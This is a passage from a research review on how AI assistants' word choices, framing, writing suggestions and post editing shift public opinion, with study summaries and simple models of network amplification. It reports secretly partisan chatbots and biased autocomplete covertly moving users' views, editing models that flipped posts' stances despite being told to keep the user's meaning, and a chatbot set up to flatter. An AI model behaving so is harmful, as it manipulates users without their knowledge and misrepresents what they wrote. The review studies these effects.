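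In the first study, 176 Republicans read all ten headlines, each in either its original or its softened version. In the second, o3-mini could rewrite whole sentences in a style that would suit conservatives, and 176 conservatives and 172 liberals took part. This is how one headline changed, along with the average effect of each kind of change on conservatives' trust in the ten headlines:

| Version | Headline | Effect on trust, out of 7 |
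|---|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" | |
| Words replaced | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" | 0.05, not significant |
| Sentences rewritten | "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" | 0.37 |

Replacing words also did not significantly change whether readers thought the headline told the whole story or whether they were open to its perspective. The experiment was precise enough to rule out a large effect on trust. The margin of error runs from −0.07 to 0.17 points, and ratings in the pretest had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so an effect much larger than d = 0.1 is unlikely.

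Participants did not find the softened headlines significantly less biased against conservatives. A separate group of 100 conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, rated the softened ones as less biased, but only by 3.7 points out of 100. An assistant's users normally see just one version, as the first group did.

The rewritten headlines changed the meaning as well as the wording. "Viewed as permitting discrimination" is a weaker claim than the original because it attributes the accusation to someone else instead of making it outright. Conservatives therefore had good reason to find it more trustworthy. Liberals also trusted the rewritten headlines slightly more. The contrast between the two studies is suggestive, but it isn't a randomised comparison because they took place three months apart with different participants.

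Changing even a single word can change a claim. An "attack" on a law could be an attempt to repeal it, while "criticism" is only speech. Feroz and Kunst asked other conservatives to compare the original headlines with the new versions. In 24% of judgments about the softened headlines and 38% about the rewritten ones, they said a factual claim had changed.

The study's main limitation is that it measured trust and openness rather than judgments of the executive order. A reader can distrust MSNBC equally under either wording and still judge the order less harshly after reading "criticism". Conservatives who already distrusted the channel may also have discounted anything it published, while an AI assistant's users are usually less suspicious of it.

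In a second experiment that held the substance fixed, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles on language models or recommendation systems (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*). One version described the systems in human terms, for example by mentioning how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned "the mechanisms behind them".

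Participants read seven or eight pages that used either humanlike or plain wording. Before and after reading, they answered questions on subjects such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. The wording had little or no effect on their views. This is a stronger null result than a test of a single swapped word would give, because participants saw the wording repeatedly.

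Hou and colleagues also had 97 of their 815 participants read articles warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, and those participants' views shifted substantially. An experiment can fail to find an effect because its questions are insensitive or its readers are inattentive. Since the same questions detected the effect of an argument, they could probably have detected a large effect of wording too.

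However, the articles gave readers plenty of detail, and most people had presumably already heard a lot about AI. Words seem to matter most when readers depend on them to work out what happened, so one would expect little effect here.

### Making messages more polite

AI can also change the tone of what people write to each other. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had 1,574 Americans each chat online with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, before sending certain messages. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged their view as legitimate, or made the message more polite.

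People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The rewritten messages contained more positive emotion and more hedging but covered the same topics. People in these conversations, especially those whose partner had the assistant, felt better understood and were more willing to respect their opponents' views. Their attitudes to gun policy did not change.

The treatment changed the tone of messages, which is closer to changing their wording than their arguments. But it softened how people addressed each other, not the terms they used for what they were discussing. Adding "I can see you care a lot about this issue" to a message about gun deaths is kind, but it doesn't make the deaths sound milder. The null result therefore shows that politeness can leave political opinions unchanged, but it doesn't show the same for euphemisms. Many participants also received little of the treatment, because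 only 44% were in chats that lasted the intended length.

Politeness may still affect opinions indirectly by changing whom people talk to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) had 711 people discuss controversial topics in small groups and let them move between groups. When an AI suggested messages that considered the other members' perspectives, conversations became more positive and people with different opinions were more likely to stay in the same group. Suggestions based only on the user's own view had no such effect, and neither did just telling people to consider others' perspectives.

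If milder language keeps people talking to their opponents, they will encounter more competing frames, whose effects tend to cancel out. An assistant that softens messages between people could then make them harder to sway. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that softening always has the same effect.

### Stressing benefits or harms

Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, where many people read them without having asked for an AI's view. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. These are the differences from pages without a summary, in Cohen's d:

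| Outcome | Benefits stressed | Harms stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09, not significant | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04, not significant | −0.23 |

The treatment combined emphasis with information, since people who saw no summary also missed any facts it contained. The effects on attitudes are about as large as the typical framing effect in political research (0.26), so readers don't seem to resist an AI's framing more than a journalist's.

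Stressing harms seemed to influence policy views more than stressing benefits did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lecheler and colleagues' results with repeated news articles suggested the same pattern. If the difference is real, an assistant that plays down harms would shift policy opinions less than one that plays them up.

Xu and colleagues also compared the same summary at the top and in the middle of the page. Moving the harm summary to the top increased its influence, but only on attitudes (d = 0.17). The benefit summary's gain was smaller and not significant. This is an unusually clean test of prominence because the wording was identical in both positions. The result suggests that where an assistant puts a consideration can matter more than a milder synonym did in the headline experiment.

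People who knew less about an issue were more influenced by the summaries of benefits. Familiarity made no clear difference for summaries of harms, so the results only partly support the idea that framing works best on unfamiliar subjects. People who trusted AI more were also generally more influenced.

### When the assistant helps with the writing

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether an assistant that suggests how to finish sentences can influence users' writing and opinions. They had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, the people who used this assistant were twice as likely as those without help to write a paragraph that agreed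 with it. They were also more likely to hold its opinion in a survey afterwards.

It is unsurprising that a biased assistant produces biased paragraphs, especially if participants wanted to finish quickly. The change in the later survey is more interesting, but participants had just read the assistant's arguments, which might have changed their minds even if they had written nothing.

In a follow-up to earlier work by some of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions in favour of testing from GPT-3.5. To separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the arguments themselves, a third group read the AI's arguments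 as a list and then wrote alone.

People who received the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the effect size (Cohen's d) is roughly 0.4. Seeing the assistant's arguments in a list had a weaker effect, so something about writing with the assistant added to their influence.

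In the second experiment, GPT-4 helped people write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how each person's view changed. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the views of people who used the assistant again moved towards its position, while the views of those without it did not change.

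One explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from what they have written. Another is that they adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting what they have written. Neither fully explains the shift, because about 30% of the people in the first experiment accepted no suggestions and still moved towards the AI's position. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this group may have differed from the rest to begin with. But users can also remember the argument in a suggestion they rejected.

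The AI's suggestions were plainly arguments for a position, which an ordinary assistant has no instruction to push. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

If writing strengthens an assistant's influence, a euphemism might affect users more in an email they send than in an answer they read. For example, a manager who accepts "career transition" in an email announcing dismissals has used the term as their own wording. The autocomplete experiments make this difference plausible, but nobody has tested it with a single term.

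### Chatbots with a political or moral position

Of the experiments in this section, those with partisan chatbots are the least like a test of wording alone. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat with a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. One task was about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was.

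The biased chatbots changed opinions even among people from the other party. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction as Democrats who used the neutral one (e^0.98, from the study's coefficient of 0.98). The conservative chatbot did not move Republicans significantly further than the neutral one did, probably because they already agreed.

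The neutral chatbot also moved both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. Comparing only the two chatbots would therefore suggest that the liberal one had no influence. As with euphemisms, the result depends on the baseline, and a text that its makers consider neutral may be an unreliable one.

In the other task, participants played a mayor who divided money among four services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The task measured decisions rather than opinions, although the money was imaginary. Participants had to submit their budget to the chatbot for feedback, and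 48% asked what it would do, so they were largely responding to advice.

The moral theory a chatbot uses can have a similar influence. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned like a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other reasoned like a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on overall welfare. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot and judged each dilemma afterwards.

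In half of the dilemmas, harming someone would lead to a better overall outcome. In the other half the harm did too little good, so both theories rejected it. Researchers can estimate a person's two tendencies from the share of harmful acts they reject in each half:

utilitarian = rejected when harm does little good − rejected when harm does more good

deontological = rejected when harm does more good / (1 − utilitarian)

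Someone who rejects nine out of ten harmful acts when they do little good and six out of ten when they do more good gets a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3, and a deontological score of 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86.

In the second study, with 274 people, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores (d = 0.77) and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67), compared with a group that had no chatbot. These are large effects, and much of the shift in the first study remained two weeks later. But people answered each dilemma just after discussing it with the chatbot, and the follow-up repeated the dilemmas, so some may have remembered a conclusion about a particular case without adopting the theory behind it.

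Lyu and colleagues then asked participants about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, including legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. Participants with higher deontological scores tended to agree less with ten of the policies and to be less willing to vote for each of the 11. One of the policies had a rather mild name, "Comprehensive Terrorist Interrogation Methods". The utilitarian chatbot's effect on moral scores did not affect support for the policies.

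This is the best evidence that a chatbot's moral outlook can affect users' views on political questions it never discussed, but it is indirect. The researchers estimated how much the chatbot changed users' moral scores and how well those scores predicted policy views, then combined the two estimates. They randomly assigned the chatbot but not the moral scores, so another trait could explain some of the link between scores and policy views. For example, a cautious person might both reject harmful acts in dilemmas and oppose new policies.

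Teng and colleagues' chatbot, which argued for leniency or strictness towards misconduct, had even larger immediate effects (d between 0.74 and 1.58), though only 53 people took part. All three chatbots gave reasons, while the polite messages about gun policy did not change policy opinions. This comparison suggests that an assistant's arguments matter far more than its politeness.

### Whether noticing the bias helps

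Most people in the autocomplete experiments did not realise that the AI was biased. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes. The warnings clearly didn't remove the effect, though with 1,097 people spread over several groups, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction.

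*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels warning about flattery on a chatbot instructed to take the user's side in a personal conflict. As the title indicates, the labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not make it less influential.

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who noticed the chatbot's bias moved towards its position about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less. Neither noticing the bias nor knowledge of AI was randomly assigned. The bias may have been easiest to notice in the conversations where it was strongest, which would hide any protective effect of noticing it.

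These failures are weaker evidence about euphemisms than they seem. Someone who learns that an assistant opposes the death penalty can still think its point about the Eighth Amendment is a good one, because a biased source doesn't make an argument worse. But if a milder word influences readers only as a hint about the facts, it should stop influencing them once they know that the assistant always uses it.

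A warning about vocabulary might therefore work where a warning about arguments fails. It would probably have to be specific, for example by noting that the assistant uses the same term for mild and severe interrogations. A general notice that AI can make mistakes or be biased doesn't show readers which words to discount or in which direction.

### How to test an assistant's wording alone

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would have an assistant answer ordinary questions about subjects like an interrogation, a deportation or a round of dismissals. A program would then insert a mild, plain or harsh term at the same places in each answer and leave everything else unchanged. Comparing against the plain term would show whether any effect comes from the mild term or the harsh one.

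Choosing the terms is the hardest part. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had a language model propose pairs of contested terms and then checked the pairs themselves, which was reasonable for a test of models. A test of human readers should also have independent raters judge whether the two versions state the same facts. Feroz and Kunst's raters saw a factual change in about a quarter of cases even when the AI had replaced only single words or short phrases. Dropping every such pair would make the test cleaner but remove many of the loaded terms that people worry about, so it would be better to report results with and without these pairs.

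Half of the participants should read a brief answer and half a detailed one. Walker and colleagues found in their experiments that details reduced the effect of euphemisms. If details also reduce this effect in an assistant's answers, the assistant could easily include them.

The questions participants answer after reading should avoid all of the competing terms. For example, participants who read "enhanced interrogation" could rate how wrong it was to keep a prisoner awake for several days. The researchers should also ask participants what they think the interrogators did. If readers of the mild term imagine gentler methods than other readers do, they have inferred different facts from the term. If they imagine the same methods but judge them less harshly, the word itself has changed their judgment.

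One more group should read an argument, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment. If the argument changes people's judgments and the milder term doesn't, inattention can't explain the null result.

Feroz and Kunst had six OpenAI models answer as Republicans with the same characteristics as their human participants. The softened words significantly affected all six models' answers but had no detectable effect on the humans. A company that tested its assistant's vocabulary on simulated participants instead of people could conclude that wording matters much more than it does.

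The experiment would have to be large, because the effect of a single term may be tiny. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of significance, the number of people in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a d of 0.05, which is close to the average for individual metaphorical expressions, that is about 6,300 people per group. A few changes to the design would reduce the number:

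| Design | Total for two wordings |
|---|---|
| Each person reads one answer and gives one judgment | 12,600 |
| The same, with opinions also measured weeks earlier | 6,400 |
| Each person reads ten answers, five with each wording | 1,000 |

The second figure assumes that earlier and later opinions correlate at 0.7. The third assumes that one person's judgments on different topics correlate at 0.2 and that the wording affects judgments on every topic equally. Each design would need more people if it added the plain term, the detailed answers or the group that reads an argument.

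The cheapest design has two drawbacks. People who see an assistant write "torture" in one answer and "soft commission" in the next may notice the inconsistency, which real users would rarely see. Ten topics are also too few to show the general effect of an assistant's wording, particularly if that effect is large for obscure events and close to zero for immigration. A sensible compromise would draw each person's ten answers from a pool of a hundred or more and show each person only one kind of wording, though this would require a larger sample.

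Ruling out an effect of a given size would take slightly more people than detecting one. If the true effect is zero, researchers would need about 6,900 people per group in the simplest design to have an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.05 in either direction. Feroz and Kunst paid their participants £1.50 each for about 13 minutes. At that rate, paying 13,800 people in two groups would cost about £21,000.

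## From small individual effects to public opinion

A shift too small to notice in any one reader can still change which view has majority support if it reaches most of the public and is always in the same direction. An assistant's vocabulary might have this effect because a few models answer hundreds of millions of people. The total effect also depends on how often people meet the wording and whether they pass its influence on to others.

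### How many people a small shift moves

Suppose that views on an interrogation policy follow a bell curve and that the public is evenly divided. If everyone becomes more favourable by 0.1 standard deviations, support rises from 50% to 54%. In a country with 200 million adults, that is 8 million more supporters. These people were only slightly opposed before, so a small shift was enough to change which side they were on.

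The result changes little if the shift is uneven. If 10% of people shift by one standard deviation and the rest don't shift, the average shift is still 0.1 standard deviations, and support rises to 53.4%.

The assumption that opinions follow a bell curve matters more, because few people are near the middle on a polarised subject. If the public splits into two equal camps whose centres are four standard deviations apart (measured within each camp), the same average shift raises support only to about 51.2%. The 4-point estimate is therefore too high for a subject like abortion and more realistic for one on which people haven't taken sides.

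A small shift can also shrink the group with the strongest feelings. If judgments of a practice follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people rate it more than two standard deviations worse than average. If milder wording makes everyone's judgment 0.1 standard deviations less harsh, only 1.8% remain beyond that point, about a fifth fewer. These may be the people who organise protests, but they are probably also the hardest to sway through word choice, so the actual drop would be smaller.

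An assistant reaches only part of the public. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across 48 countries and territories in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, though Press Gazette reports that it isn't rising in the UK and the US. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would raise support by 0.4 points if it affected only that 10%, instead of 4 points if it affected everyone. But news use understates exposure, because people also read assistants' wording in homework, work emails and search summaries.

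### Shared and independent biases

Suppose that 100 equally popular newspapers each have their own habits of wording, which shift their readers by about 0.1 standard deviations in unrelated directions. Across the public, these shifts mostly cancel, leaving an average shift of about 0.1 / √100, or 0.01 standard deviations. If everyone instead uses one assistant that shifts its users by 0.1, the average shift is the full 0.1.

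Real sources are rarely independent. If the biases of any two sources correlate at ρ, the typical average bias of n sources is

average bias = b × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where b is the typical bias of one source. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 100 newspapers have an average bias of 0.046, not 0.01. On some words, the press has been almost unanimous, as American newspapers and cable news once were on "illegal". An assistant that always wrote "undocumented" would have replaced one shared bias with another.

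Competition between assistants would reduce their combined effect on public opinion only if their biases differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77. If their biases in wording were as similar, the average bias of three equally popular assistants would typically still be 92% as large as the bias of one.

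That correlation probably overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any real bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. When any two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

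Random picking is a weak baseline for judging whether models agree too much, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the judgment always depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity between models' open-ended writing comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains under a stricter comparison.

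Training may make assistants more alike. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested ten model families on hiring decisions and found that later stages of training increased agreement between models. It did not measure vocabulary, but if companies' raters all slightly prefer polite phrasing, their assistants could independently develop the same mild vocabulary.

### What AI editing does to people's posts

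In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to link an AI's bias to public opinion. They studied AI that edits what people write to each other, as LinkedIn's "improve my post" feature did for more than two years.

Nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) had two tasks, turning a human argument into a social media post and improving an existing post. The tasks covered 13 contested topics, and the models were instructed to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

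All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. The study's main results leave out rewrites that changed sides, because a user would probably reject those. But the rates at which posts changed sides give the clearest idea of size:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour to against |
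|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (existing posts) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Classification errors account for some of these changes. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time on posts and 90% on arguments, and the researchers started only with texts that the classifiers had labeled correctly, so some rewrites would be wrongly labeled as changing sides. But these errors alone are unlikely to make the rates so lopsided.

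Other changes come from misreading. One user mocked the United Nations for its alarm about melting ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's version expressed sincere alarm and ended with a hashtag for climate action.

Much of the bias may come from a general tendency to make text more positive rather than from politics. Among rewrites that kept the original post's stance, Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. One of the three prompts was for a "more engaging" post, which invites enthusiasm. But this tendency doesn't explain the results on the death penalty or gun control, and the models' edits correlated moderately with their answers to direct opinion questions (r = 0.41).

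Rewriting a hostile post in a cheerful tone softens it, but the study measured the stance of whole posts, which can change through word choice, emphasis or argument. Many of these rewrites changed the argument.

### How a network could amplify the bias

An edited post influences its readers, who then write posts of their own, which the AI edits too. In a simple case, everyone starts with the same view, x₀. In each round, people form a new view by giving weight w to what they hear and 1 − w to their starting view, and the AI shifts every message by b. Opinion stops moving at the view x for which

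x = (1 − w)x₀ + w(x + b)

Rearranging this gives the total shift:

x − x₀ = wb / (1 − w)

If w is 0.8, opinion settles 4b from where it started. It has moved 0.8b after the first round, 1.44b after the second, and about nine-tenths of the total after the tenth. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated exposure, but here the effect builds up as people pass it to each other.

The bias grows beyond its initial size, b, only if people give more weight to others' views than to their own starting view. When the weight on others' views, w, is 0.5, the total bias is b, and when w is 0.3, it is 0.43b.

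Tsirtsis and colleagues' full model extends one by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, in which people can differ in how stubborn they are and whom they listen to. In the version they solved exactly, the AI pulls each message part of the way towards a fixed opinion that it treats as neutral. If a message keeps a share m of its distance from that opinion, everyone is equally stubborn, and each person has as much influence on others as others have on them, then

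total shift = w / (1 − wm) × the effect of editing everyone's starting view once

When w is 0.8 and m is 0.9, the multiplier is 2.9 rather than 4, because the AI's influence weakens as opinion approaches its neutral point.

The researchers then ran simulations on real networks from Twitter (about 81,000 accounts), Facebook (about 4,000) and Google Plus (about 108,000). They estimated the AI's edits from Gemma 3 12B's rewrites and assigned the AI to a fixed share of users. When 60% of Twitter users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved in the AI's direction by up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. It moved furthest when starting opinions were almost balanced and the AI's edits favoured the minority view.

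The factor of 8.9 is the largest result from a range of settings, not a forecast. In the simple formula, it would require people to give about 90% of the weight to others' opinions. The researchers took only the connections between accounts and the pattern of edits from data, and chose the starting opinions, the stubbornness and the share of users with the AI themselves.

### Testing the assumptions

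Experiments support the idea that people average their own views with those of others, but nobody has measured w for a political subject on these networks. The model also assumes that everyone stays permanently attached to their starting view, so the amplified effect would fade if the editing stopped. With a w of 0.8, the accumulated shift would shrink by a fifth in every round.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also let both people's attachment to their starting views and their use of AI change over time. The average opinion moved less in the AI's direction when people held less firmly to their starting views after hearing very different ones. It moved further when people with strong opinions were quicker to stop using the AI. Both results are counterintuitive, so it is hard to predict how changing habits would affect the average opinion.

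It is also doubtful that any bias stays constant, because companies keep changing their products. LinkedIn withdrew its feature in 2026. On X, the researchers used 78 posts about abortion to test a button that asks Grok to explain a post. Grok's claims supported the post's side 35% of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts. The difference came mainly from an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary. Without that instruction, there was no significant bias. A company can therefore create or remove a bias for every user by changing one instruction.

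The model also omits counter-speech. Suppose that of the 0.8 weight people give to others, 0.2 goes to sources that the AI doesn't edit and that keep repeating the original view. Opinion then settles 0.6b / 0.4, or 1.5b, from its starting point, instead of the 4b it would reach without those sources. If the AI also edits only a tenth of the remaining messages, the total shift falls to 0.15b, which is less than b, so the network no longer amplifies the effect.

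It is realistic to expect many people to use few or none of an AI's suggestions, as happened in Huq and colleagues' group discussions. The suggestions still made some groups' conversations more positive, so an AI can influence a group in which only some members use it.

### Do people pick up an assistant's words?

A milder vocabulary could also spread if people start using the words themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for this in speech, where people can't paste in an AI's text (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024). The 2026 version of the study covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged unscripted.

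To estimate how often people would have used each word that ChatGPT favours if ChatGPT didn't exist, the researchers combined other words whose use had followed the same path before its release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared about 44% more often than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. Across all kinds of podcasts, "delve" rose by only about 9%, and in sports podcasts it fell slightly.

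An experiment with 496 people tested whether a chatbot can change the words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

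None of these words was politically loaded. A person who says "undocumented" may be taking a side, unlike someone who calls a cup a mug. People are probably more careful with political words, so the 58% figure is likely too high for them. People can also adopt a word without adopting the judgment it implies. For example, someone can learn to say "enhanced interrogation" and still find the practice appalling.

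Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in the podcasts. An assistant that never writes "torture" might therefore add a euphemism to people's vocabulary without removing the harsher word.

Second, the use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words typical of AI writing, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common. A euphemism that people recognise as typical of AI could face the same backlash as "delve", but an ordinary-sounding one might not.

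### Less variety in writing

When many people use the same assistant, their writing also becomes more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed over 880,000 texts and found that, after ChatGPT's release, the complexity of writing varied less from text to text in Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news. The amount of AI-written text predicted later falls in variety for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

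The timing alone can't prove that AI was responsible, and variety in the abstracts was already falling. So the researchers also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite texts from before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity typically fell by 21 to 50%, while the meaning stayed much the same. Not every combination of model and instruction had this effect.

The study also used a more political measure than complexity. The researchers trained classifiers to guess an author's party from a text. After an AI had rewritten the texts, the classifiers guessed less accurately and more often labelled Republicans as Democrats. This fits the evidence that AI models' phrasing resembles that of Democrats. But the classifiers had modest accuracy even on the original texts, so they are only a rough guide to what a human reader would notice.

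If readers infer a writer's sympathies from word choice, this loss of variety removes a clue. A post by a hard-line opponent of immigration and one by a moderate would look more alike after an assistant polished both. Readers might then underestimate how much people disagree.

### Reasons to expect a small total

People usually encounter more than one framing of a prominent subject, and the effects of opposing framings tend to cancel out. Assistants also sometimes repeat a user's own terms instead of substituting different ones. These are the best reasons to expect an assistant's word choices to have little effect on opinions about familiar disputes, but they hardly apply to obscure events that a user reads about only once.

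The biases of rival assistants may partly cancel out. Grok's explanations leaned pro-life, while Gemma's edits made posts about abortion more favourable to it. But in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study, editing models from different families had largely similar biases, so competition probably reduces the overall bias less than one would expect from the number of companies.

In one attempt to find AI influence in a real crowd, Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the forecasts AI models later produced, but only about as much as one would expect from people learning the truth. This is weak evidence that the public is equally resistant to AI influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and because skilled forecasters are unlikely to copy a less accurate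 model.

The weak effect of framing on behaviour is less reassuring than it used to be. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The AI versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures, so a small effect on attitudes doesn't guarantee a small effect on behaviour.

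However, those participants were paid to talk with an AI that was urging them to do one easy thing. The gain in signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI that uses a euphemism in an answer about interrogation isn't urging anyone to do anything, so people have much less reason to act.

### Reasons to expect a large total

People send ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, and about 49% of them ask for information or advice, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If 1% of all messages (an invented figure) touched on a contested subject, that would be 25 million a day. As in the picture-guessing game, most people would not notice a pattern in the wording, so they would have no reason to correct for it.

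Text written by an assistant can also end up in the training data of later models. Suppose that human writers use a milder term half the time and that training doubles the odds of it, so the first model uses it 67% of the time. If half of the next model's training text comes from the first, the term appears 58% of the time in that text and 74% of the time in the second model's output. In later models the share levels off at about 78%, because half of the training text still comes from people. If people adopt the term too, as they did with "delve", the human text limits the increase less.

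Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a more alarming version of this loop. In their model, an AI learns from its users' beliefs while the users learn from the AI, and both sides mistake the echo of their own beliefs for new evidence. The group becomes permanently confident in a false belief whenever

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

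With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 on both sides is enough, where 1 means trusting the other side as much as oneself. The result holds only if nobody ever realises they are counting the same evidence twice. It also concerns beliefs about questions that have a true answer, and the choice between two acceptable words may not have one.

Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with OpenAI's models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped abruptly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In some cases, however, the variety rose over time. A new version can also attract different users or tasks, so the drops don't prove that the AI narrowed anyone's beliefs.

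### What usage data could settle

The total is roughly the product of a few quantities that nobody outside the companies knows. These are three invented cases, using the accumulated shifts that the repeated-exposure formula gives for one exposure, weekly exposure and daily exposure to a word that shifts judgment by 0.02 standard deviations:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who get answers on the subject | 10% | 30% | 60% |
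| Answers in which the assistant changes the word | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Accumulated shift in standard deviations | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Multiplier from people influencing each other | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average shift across the public | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.22 |
| Change in support from 50% | 0.02 points | 0.2 points | 8.6 points |

The high case is about 360 times the low one, but it is much less plausible because it assumes that most adults ask about the same subject every day. For any single subject, the true effect is probably closer to the middle case or below it, though small effects on hundreds of subjects could still be important.

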